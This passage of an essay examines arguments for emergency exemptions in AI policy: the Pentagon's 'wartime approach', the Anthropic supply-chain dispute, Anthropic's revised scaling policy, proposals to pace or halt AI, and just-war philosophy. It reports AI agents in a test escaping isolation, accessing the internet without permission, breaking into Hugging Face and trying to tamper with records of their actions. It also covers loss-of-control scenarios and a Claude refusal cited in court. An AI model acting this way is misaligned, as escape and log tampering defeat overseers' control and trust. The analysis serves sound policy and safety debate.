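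The investor Marc Andreessen, who objected to the idea, said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is one man's account of private meetings, and the administration published no such plan. The precedent in physics is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has seen it. Congress has passed no such law for AI.

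Secrecy also makes the other conditions harder to check. If the evidence about a rival's progress is classified, outsiders have to trust that the emergency is real and that leaders have studied the case honestly.

### The Pentagon's "wartime approach"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the administration now calls the secretary of defense), sent senior officials a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it he asks for the latest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers" he lists what must no longer cause delays: rules on data sharing, security approvals for software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and may waive any requirement not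 set by statute.

Hegseth uses war as an analogy and claims no emergency power. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, but some of the Pentagon's internal testing rules protect soldiers and bystanders from weapons that misfire, and waiving one of those to save time could wrong someone. Hegseth's stated reason for hurrying is dominance. He writes that America already leads its adversaries and must build on that lead in a race that will last "for the foreseeable future", whereas Britain in 1940 risked imminent defeat.

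Hegseth writes in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it is unclear what he means by alignment. In AI research, the word means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If he means it in that sense, he is telling the armed forces to accept models that may not do as they are told. But he does not define the word, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" describe policies that agree with one another, as when he wants the department's AI guidance to match his directives. He may well have meant that offices should not wait until everyone's plans fit together. His instructions on testing and certification are clearer evidence that he puts speed ahead of caution.

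Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI services contracts within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military applications. These requirements led to a dispute with Anthropic.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump later rescinded the order that imposed this safety rule.

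In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same act to remove Anthropic's restrictions on military use of its model Claude. The company had agreed to drop most of its limits, but still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth met the company's executives on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might declare it essential to national security under the act and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he also spoke of making the company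 tailor its model to the military's needs.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates two demands the government might have made. One was for the same model without the contract terms. The law on this is unsettled, though he thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government. The other was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. This looks much more like forcing a company to make a new product, which the act does not clearly allow. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour.

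In a statement quoted by DW, Amodei said that as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models. If that is right, removing them would have gained the armed forces little time, which weakens the emergency argument for the threat. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, cited the race in arguing against the threat, warning that using the act against American companies would weaken the country's position against China.

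Hegseth chose the supply chain designation. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He made formal designations under two statutes in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Both courts had to consider urgency, because the government had acted without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had shown no urgent need to skip those steps and that a general appeal to national security was not enough. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, and noted that Hegseth had offered to treat Anthropic as essential days before calling it a threat.

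The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result on 25 September under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found Hegseth's worry reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent. The majority accepted that the department had skipped mandatory steps but held the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

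The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the same order, the court asked what counts as an "urgent national-security interest" that would justify shortened procedures, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

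The Pentagon's central argument is reasonable. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, arguing that a supplier on which missions depend should not keep control over lawful military uses of its product. That argument would hold in any year and against any enemy. The urgency the government claimed in court concerned soldiers in current operations, and as these accounts describe the rulings, the race to AGI played no part in either.

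Officials may have considered the Defense Production Act again in November 2026. Hegseth and his deputy discussed using it to press the chipmaker Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang as chief executive after he resigned, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The report relies on three unnamed people, and an unnamed Pentagon official quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* said the conversations never happened. The second Trump administration has formally used the act's exemption from antitrust law, but for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

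### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic loosened a limit it had placed on itself, though nothing in its announcement connects the two. In a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023, the company had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

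Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that promise with two lists, one of what the company plans to do whatever others do, and one of what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It calls this a "collective action problem" and argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, so the world may end up less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who put it more bluntly to Time, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

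Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for others to act. Washington had turned against regulation. And no single company could put in place some of the safeguards that the old policy implied. Its example was the highest standard in a RAND study on protecting models from theft by the most capable states, a standard RAND had called "currently not possible".

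Anthropic does not claim an emergency, and the rivals it has in mind are other developers rather than a hostile state. But its reasoning is a smaller-scale version of the racing argument's fifth premise, that a limit binding only one competitor makes that competitor fall behind and so should be dropped. The company writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Under Walzer's doctrine, such a forecast could not justify breaking a serious moral rule. It is less clear whether a company does any serious wrong by withdrawing a voluntary promise, which depends on who had relied on it.

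One defender of Anthropic's policy change notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

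Part of the old pledge remains, with conditions. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety measures when it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for their own. So the company would accept restraint if everyone else did, as one would expect of somebody who races out of fear. But neither promise applies when the evidence is unclear, and laboratories cannot see much of what goes on inside each other. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

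### Limits that survived

The courts kept some of the limits in place. Judge Lin's injunction against the wider designation remained in force after the Washington ruling, and the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to tell contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes it as voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, and says such promises can come to shape what courts and customers consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law enforces it, but Trump signed it two weeks after rejecting calls for a slower pace, and the companies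 included Anthropic, which his administration was still fighting in court.

State laws go further because they are legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited both laws and the European Union's code of practice as signs that governments had begun to require the kind of framework it once adopted voluntarily.

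In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump wrote that the United States was competing with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies could win only if they were free of burdensome regulation. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's companies still had to publish their safety frameworks.

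## The case that AI itself is the emergency

Other writers agree that an emergency may be close but think the danger is the technology itself, whichever country builds it. They fear loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they built. A country that won the race and then lost control of its AI would gain nothing by winning. These writers' proposals range from outside inspectors in AI companies to air strikes on data centres, and the harshest need an exemption from ordinary rules as much as racing does.

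### Why control might fail soon

In July 2026 OpenAI gave hacking tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), each meant to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite the incident in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as a sign that AI systems can escape the limits their makers set. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

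Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He, like Chan and colleagues, also worries about the intelligence explosion on which Aschenbrenner's argument relies. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An explosion would require this automated workforce to grow faster than improvements become harder to find. The returns to research effort, written *r*, measure which effect is stronger. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the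 same rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else held progress back, the pace would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half.

Those are large assumptions. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and if they need proportionally more of it as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028, but that would fall short of doing all AI research.

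### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them had signed it, including Amodei and Pachocki. The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

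In September Amodei asked for a slowdown. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the access its own employees have, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so he wants a waiver. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

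Amodei fears rival states as well as the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), his follow-up essay, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter controls on chips for China and better protection against model theft, so that China cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

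Whether the United States can slow down and still lead depends on how China keeps up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six or seven months behind, and says they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. On this view, limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

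That might be enough for Amodei, but not for people who think safety research needs much longer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So if talks failed, even he would go fast enough to stay ahead of China.

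### A halt, and force to keep it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants AI development to stop. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in a March 2023 *Time* article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that governments should track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even in a country that had not signed the agreement. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

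MIRI's later work is more detailed and puts less emphasis on bombing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. At some point they would use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophe, which could take decades. Enforcement would rely largely on controlling specialised chips, since training a leading model takes many thousands of them.

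Barnett and Scher compare this plan for a halt with an American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. They judge the dangers of losing control of AI and of war to be low under a halt and high under the national project. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits, and they see a moderate risk that it would keep harmful arrangements in place for a long time.

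### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to stop one another from gaining sole control of superintelligence, even without a treaty. A state that tried might succeed and dominate the others, or lose control and destroy everyone, so its rivals would have reason to interfere either way. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start one. They reject a crash programme like the one the US-China Commission had recommended a few months earlier, because they think it would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat.

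The acts they describe start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. A state could then openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and after that bomb the data centre itself. In dire circumstances it might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary, but expect leaders who considered it to argue that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse. That is a supreme emergency argument, though they don't call it one. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, which would reduce bystander deaths, although an attack on a power plant could still cut off power to homes and hospitals.

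Barnett and Scher doubt that such a standoff would last. It requires security tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but loose enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. Chan and colleagues, whose other proposals are much milder, also ask countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research.

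### Which proposals need an exemption

Most of what advocates of slowing down want can be justified without claiming an emergency. Legislatures already regulate medicines and aircraft, and they could likewise require companies to test their models or limit how fast they develop them. Property rights routinely give way to laws of that kind. Closing a data centre without legal authority or a hearing, because there seemed to be no time, would be an emergency measure. Chan and colleagues want governments and data centre operators to prepare ways of pausing particular research, but they warn that a badly designed power to do so could let a government slow everyone except a favoured company. The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic shows that a government may also single out a company it dislikes.

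A treaty's inspections and limits do not override the sovereignty of a state that has agreed to them. But Yudkowsky's air strike, or the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, could hit a country that had never signed such a treaty and had attacked nobody. Either would violate that country's sovereignty, and bombing would also break the ban on the use of force between states.

Churchill's plan for Norwegian waters is a closer precedent for such a strike than the bombing of German cities. The attacker would be aiming at machines, and might defend the deaths of engineers as a foreseen side effect if it gave warning and took risks to spare them. It would still wrong a country that had done it no harm, just as the minefields wronged Norway. Accepting a risk of nuclear war is far worse, because it endangers millions of people who have no part in building AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors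 feared that officials in a race might make a similar bargain, gambling with everyone's lives to beat a rival rather than to stop an AI.

### The same conditions applied

The danger these writers describe is more extreme than the one in the racing argument. Human extinction would end every community, including those whose rights the emergency measures override, and Walzer ranked only the destruction of humanity above the loss of a community. The argument also doesn't depend on showing that American rule would be better than Chinese rule, or on guessing what Xi Jinping would do with superintelligence. The cause is easier to defend as just, at least when the enforcer accepts the same limits. Amodei's version is open to suspicion because he also wants to preserve the American lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*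 calling Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

The case is much weaker on imminence. Amodei's forecast for the next year concerns a botnet, which would be a disaster but would not end a community. Chan and colleagues mention extinction only as the extreme end of what might follow a loss of control, and Barnett and Scher think AI smarter than the smartest people might arrive in the 2020s or the 2030s. The only danger extreme enough to qualify as a supreme emergency is therefore still a forecast. Walzer found much the same fault in Churchill's 1939 note, although these writers can point to an actual incident. They also treat evidence better than Kuiken did when he told the Commission to assume that China might surprise them at any time. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly it is making their models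 more efficient, so that governments could see whether an explosion had started.

They add that once an explosion begins, it may be too late to act. If so, a state that waited until the danger was imminent in Walzer's sense would have waited too long. This is a good reason to prepare early, as the employees' letter asks, but it does not justify striking early.

Force also fails the test of last resort for now. Britain had no legal means of removing the German army, but the United States could restrict much of the world's most advanced AI work by regulating companies on its own soil. Washington would struggle to defend bombing a Chinese data centre while letting American companies do more advanced work. Lifland, who would pause first, then negotiate, and resume only if negotiation fails, takes last resort more seriously than any advocate of racing quoted so far.

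It is less certain that the measures would work. Amodei offers the Cold War limits on missiles as a model for an agreed speed limit, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering everyday questions. Anthropic thinks a real slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to agree, which the Council on Foreign Relations calls an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Outside evaluators could check from within if every country let them in. Amodei also takes banking supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they matter only because governments can impose serious penalties. Bombing would destroy the machines, but not the knowledge of how to build them or copies of a model stored elsewhere.

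Walzer also requires that the alarm not be hysterical or self-serving. Karpf notes that Amodei has not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and thinks his moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be aligned. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small, and that he has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy. Slightly under half of the early signatures on the employees' letter also came from Anthropic. But people who warn that their own product may be catastrophic are not obviously exaggerating for profit, and Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. The university researchers who co-wrote the September paper have less to gain.

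Emergency measures are especially hard to end when their purpose is to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher do state a condition that would end the emergency and the measures it justified, but nobody knows when or whether it will be met. The Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence, which the AI Safety Newsletter says more than 50,000 people signed, would similarly keep the moratorium in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it. A treaty can reasonably last for decades, but a permission to bomb countries that stay outside it would no longer be an exception if it lasted that long. Britain's permission to bomb lasted about two years.

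These writers also say little about guilt. Chan and colleagues take into account the benefits lost when progress is delayed, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, knows what delay can mean for a patient. But in their articles, neither Yudkowsky nor Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain what an attacker would owe the engineers it killed or the country it bombed if the danger turned out not to be real.

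## The case against any emergency exemption

The case for racing and the case for bombing data centres rely on the same principle, that a great enough danger can permit a serious wrong. Many philosophers reject this principle, and others would narrow it so much that it would almost never apply. They have mostly debated the deliberate killing of civilians, using the British bombing of Germany as their main case.

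### The rule without exceptions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe is the best-known modern defender of an absolute ban on deliberately killing innocent people. When Oxford University decided in 1956 to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, she opposed it because he had ordered the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her pamphlet "Mr Truman's Degree" she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Truman's defenders said the bombs had killed fewer people than an invasion of Japan would have. Anscombe replied that an invasion seemed necessary only because the Allies had insisted on unconditional surrender. She was not a pacifist and accepted that soldiers may kill other soldiers in a just war.

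Her position is narrower than the word "absolutism" suggests. C.A.J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, points out that absolutists usually make only a few prohibitions absolute, such as those on murder and rape, and can weigh consequences on other matters. Their utilitarian opponents also have an absolute rule, which is to always produce the best outcome. Coady thinks we can be surer that murder is always wrong than that we should always maximise happiness.

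Walzer respects absolutism but calls it "a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall". A leader who keeps the rule while an enemy massacres the population has put a principle ahead of the people who depended on him. Bellamy admits it is hard to say Churchill should have risked defeat to keep his own hands clean, but he defends the absolute ban by denying that leaders really face this choice.

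Bellamy argues that Britain had more options in 1940 than Walzer allows. It had the Commonwealth's help and partisans fighting in Europe. Between 1931 and 1934 an RAF officer, John Slessor, had lectured at the Army Staff College on using bombers against an enemy army's supply lines, communications and headquarters. American aircraft later attacked supply lines with great effect before the Normandy landings. But the RAF's leaders had favoured attacks on morale since Trenchard's time, so that was the option they had ready for ministers. Bellamy concludes that armed forces which refuse to target civilians develop other strategies.

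This explains well how Britain got into its position, but it is less help to a minister already in it. Slessor's plan was to support an army in the field, and by the autumn of 1940 Britain had no army on the continent. Even if Bellamy is right about 1940, he has not ruled out that some community could face the choice Walzer describes.

Practical concerns led the American philosopher Henry Shue to reject exceptions for torture. His well-known essay against torture, written in the late 1970s, allowed that it might be permissible in some extreme circumstances. The usual example is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb that is about to go off. In the story, the police have the right man, he knows where the bomb is, and torture will make him tell the truth in time. Real interrogators rarely know any of this. After the attacks of September 2001, many intellectuals accepted torture in emergencies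 that often seemed far from supreme, and in 2006 Shue withdrew his exception. He called such stories "dreamland", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His opposition is now absolute as a matter of practice. One can take this view and still admit that torture would be right in the imaginary case, because a government has to choose a rule that its officials will apply in real cases.

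### Why states and nobody else

Coady's main objection is that Walzer gives states a privilege he denies to everyone else. Walzer accepts that a government may bomb civilians to save its community, but he condemns terrorism by groups without a state. He says that such attacks are unnecessary against a democracy and bound to fail against a totalitarian state. Yet the one example he accepts, the bombing of Germany, targeted civilians in a totalitarian state. Nathanson (2010) argues in *The supreme emergency exception* that if terrorism means killing civilians indiscriminately for a political goal, as Walzer says, then the British raids before 1942 were terrorism, which Walzer claims to condemn without exception.

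Coady rejects Walzer's appeal to the highest values of international society. If that society is the society of states, he says, its members unsurprisingly rank their own survival first. A mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may feel that necessity binds her just as much. Walzer calls the terrorist's claim to have no alternative a pretence, but shows no such scepticism towards governments. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, adds that Walzer is comparatively indulgent about the uncertainty that state leaders face.

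One could defend the privilege by appealing to the duties of office, since Walzer says that a leader's job is to protect the community. Coady answers that in an emergency, general duties normally override the special duties of a role. For example, a counsellor at the University of California learned that a client meant to kill his former girlfriend. He broke confidentiality to tell the police, who took no further action, and the client murdered her. A court later held that he should also have warned the woman or her family. The general duty to save a life overrode the professional duty of confidentiality. Walzer instead lets the politician's special duty override the general duty not to kill the innocent, and Coady sees no good reason why politics should be the exception.

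Bertram thinks this leaves two consistent positions, allowing the exemption to everyone or to no one. Like Coady, he would allow it to no one. Coady argues that the exemption seems plausible only because it is so rare. If insurgents may use it, he asks, why not huge corporations on which many people's livelihoods depend, or desperate individuals? Each extension makes the idea that it can be right to do wrong look odder. *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (Schwenkenbecher, 2009) also criticises Walzer but argues that the exemption can justify terrorism against innocent people.

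Walzer has moved some way towards his critics. In a note added to an essay in 2004, he allowed that terrorism by a stateless group might be justified, but only against genocidal oppression. Two years later he wrote that attacks by Jewish militants on German civilians in the 1940s could have been excusable if they had been likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, though he thought success highly unlikely. But he now seems to set a stricter condition for stateless groups than for Britain, since, as Coady notes, a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British.

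Primoratz offers a better reply. He agrees that a stateless people has the same claim as a state, but he does not think this extends the claim to corporations. Unlike a corporation, a people provides the whole framework of its members' lives, including their ties to past and future generations. If the claim belongs to peoples because of what they stand to lose, the legal status of whoever speaks for them is irrelevant. This removes the favouritism towards states and keeps the exemption rare, so Coady's argument does not force anyone to abandon it.

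Coady also argues that in 1940 the British saw Hitler as a dangerous wrongdoer but not yet as a man who would commit genocide, and that Walzer reads later knowledge back into the decision to bomb. Lowy, in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, answers that the warnings were public. The Nuremberg laws had stripped Jews of citizenship by the mid-1930s, and newspapers abroad had reported the November 1938 attacks on synagogues, shops and homes. She concedes that this does not fully explain why the war cabinet chose to bomb. Her evidence shows that the regime was murderous, but it does not answer Coady's other point, that the threat to the British themselves was probably something less than genocide.

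### Tragedy instead of permission

The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend thinks Walzer's claim that bombing was both right and wrong is muddled. In Orend's account, a leader in a supreme emergency must either murder the enemy's civilians or let the enemy slaughter the leader's own, and both are serious moral violations. Orend calls this a moral tragedy. He expects any country to choose survival and thinks we may sometimes excuse that choice, but he denies that the country has a right to make it.

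A justified act is the right thing to do, whereas someone with an excuse did wrong but does not deserve the usual blame. Orend imagines that A tries to murder B, and B grabs a bystander as a shield. Our first thought is that B is a selfish coward, but on reflection we may decide that terror overwhelmed him and he acted more from instinct than from choice. Orend says that a country facing annihilation is in B's position.

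Primoratz finds this unconvincing as a description of governments. A soldier under fire may lose the power to think, but cabinets and military committees have time to compare options when they decide whether to bomb cities. If a minister behaved like a terrified animal, his colleagues would exclude him from the decision. The British decision supports this view, since Cherwell and the scientists who disputed his figures were not acting from instinct.

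In *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Colaner worries that treating supreme emergencies as moral tragedies weakens the rules of war. The American Civil War general William Sherman said that war is hell, meaning that those who start a war bear the guilt for everything that follows, so soldiers fighting back are blameless whatever they do. If morality condemns every option, as Orend says, then only practical questions remain, which is close to Sherman's view. Colaner thinks Walzer also helps Sherman by admitting that the rules sometimes lapse. He proposes a single principle of minimal force, under which a country with a just cause must use the least force that will bring victory.

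Orend recommends rules for using the exemption, but these fit badly with his appeal to terror as an excuse, since a leader calm enough to follow the rules can also be blamed for the decision. The idea of tragedy is easier to defend without that appeal. Parkin takes this version further, arguing that a community can justify neither waging war to prevent a great disaster nor failing to prevent it. This position is coherent, but leaders cannot use it to decide what to do.

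### What counts as a disaster

Nathanson also complains that Walzer uses two standards. For the Nazis, the test is a threat to "everything decent in our lives", and it relies on the horror that such a regime arouses. For other cases, the test is the enslavement or extermination of a people. Primoratz reports that Nathanson objects to both standards and finds the first too subjective. Walzer does not think Japan's wartime atrocities were enough for a supreme emergency, but a vivid account of them arouses the same horror, as does a survivor's account of the bombing of German and Japanese cities. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans felt that their civilisation was in danger, and supporters of Osama bin Laden probably felt the same about theirs.

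The second standard is clear, but it does not fit the British case, because Britain was not facing extermination or enslavement. Nathanson also expects people facing lesser disasters to reject it as too demanding and claim an emergency anyway. He concludes that any exception will lead governments to kill civilians in cases that Walzer would condemn, so the rule should be absolute.

Primoratz shares the complaint about vagueness but does not accept the conclusion. He finds four standards in Walzer's writing, from most to least severe: a threat to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, the extermination or enslavement of one people, and a threat to the survival and freedom of a political community. He finds a threat to morality itself unintelligible, because people keep making moral judgements in the worst conditions, as prisoners and even guards did in Nazi and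 Soviet camps. He considers the loss of political independence too small a harm to qualify, because some states deserve to lose their independence, and even when a legitimate state loses it, its people have not lost everything decent in their lives.

Primoratz also drops enslavement, because the word can mean anything from ancient slavery to the condition of Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Enslaved people can also hope to be free one day, while nobody can reverse an extermination. He adds a case that Walzer overlooks, the violent expulsion of a people from its land, which he thinks ends its common life almost as effectively as killing it. That leaves extermination and ethnic cleansing, which he calls moral disasters. He considers the deliberate killing of civilians almost absolutely wrong, and by this standard the bombing of Germany was never justified.

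His line is easier to apply than Walzer's, though it is not perfectly consistent. If enslavement belongs in a lesser class because enslaved people can hope for freedom, then expulsion should too, because expelled people can hope to return. The Soviet government, for example, deported the Chechens to Central Asia in 1944 and let them go home 13 years later.

Primoratz also responds to the slippery-slope objection. He says that any rule can be misapplied, and that the argument from misuse gets weaker as the harm from keeping the rule grows. For a people facing extermination, he argues, the possibility that someone else will later abuse the precedent is a poor reason to give up their only chance of survival. Shue could accept this and still doubt that governments will keep to the cases Primoratz has in mind.

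### How likely the disaster and the rescue must be

A leader who pleads an emergency makes two predictions, that disaster will follow without the measure and that the measure will prevent it. Walzer lets a leader wager on both without assigning probabilities. Primoratz objects that this takes seriously the scale of the threat but not the scale of the crime of killing civilians. Even in the worst case, he says, leaders need very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will work and that nothing else will. Without such reasons they must not do it, because they are wagering other people's lives.

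Primoratz's exemption requires strong evidence that attacking civilians would save the threatened people, which may be the most demanding condition in the debate. A people on the verge of destruction will seldom have such evidence, so the exemption might never apply. He seems to relax the condition in his reply to the slippery slope objection, where the threatened people merely "stand a chance" of preventing the disaster by attacking civilians.

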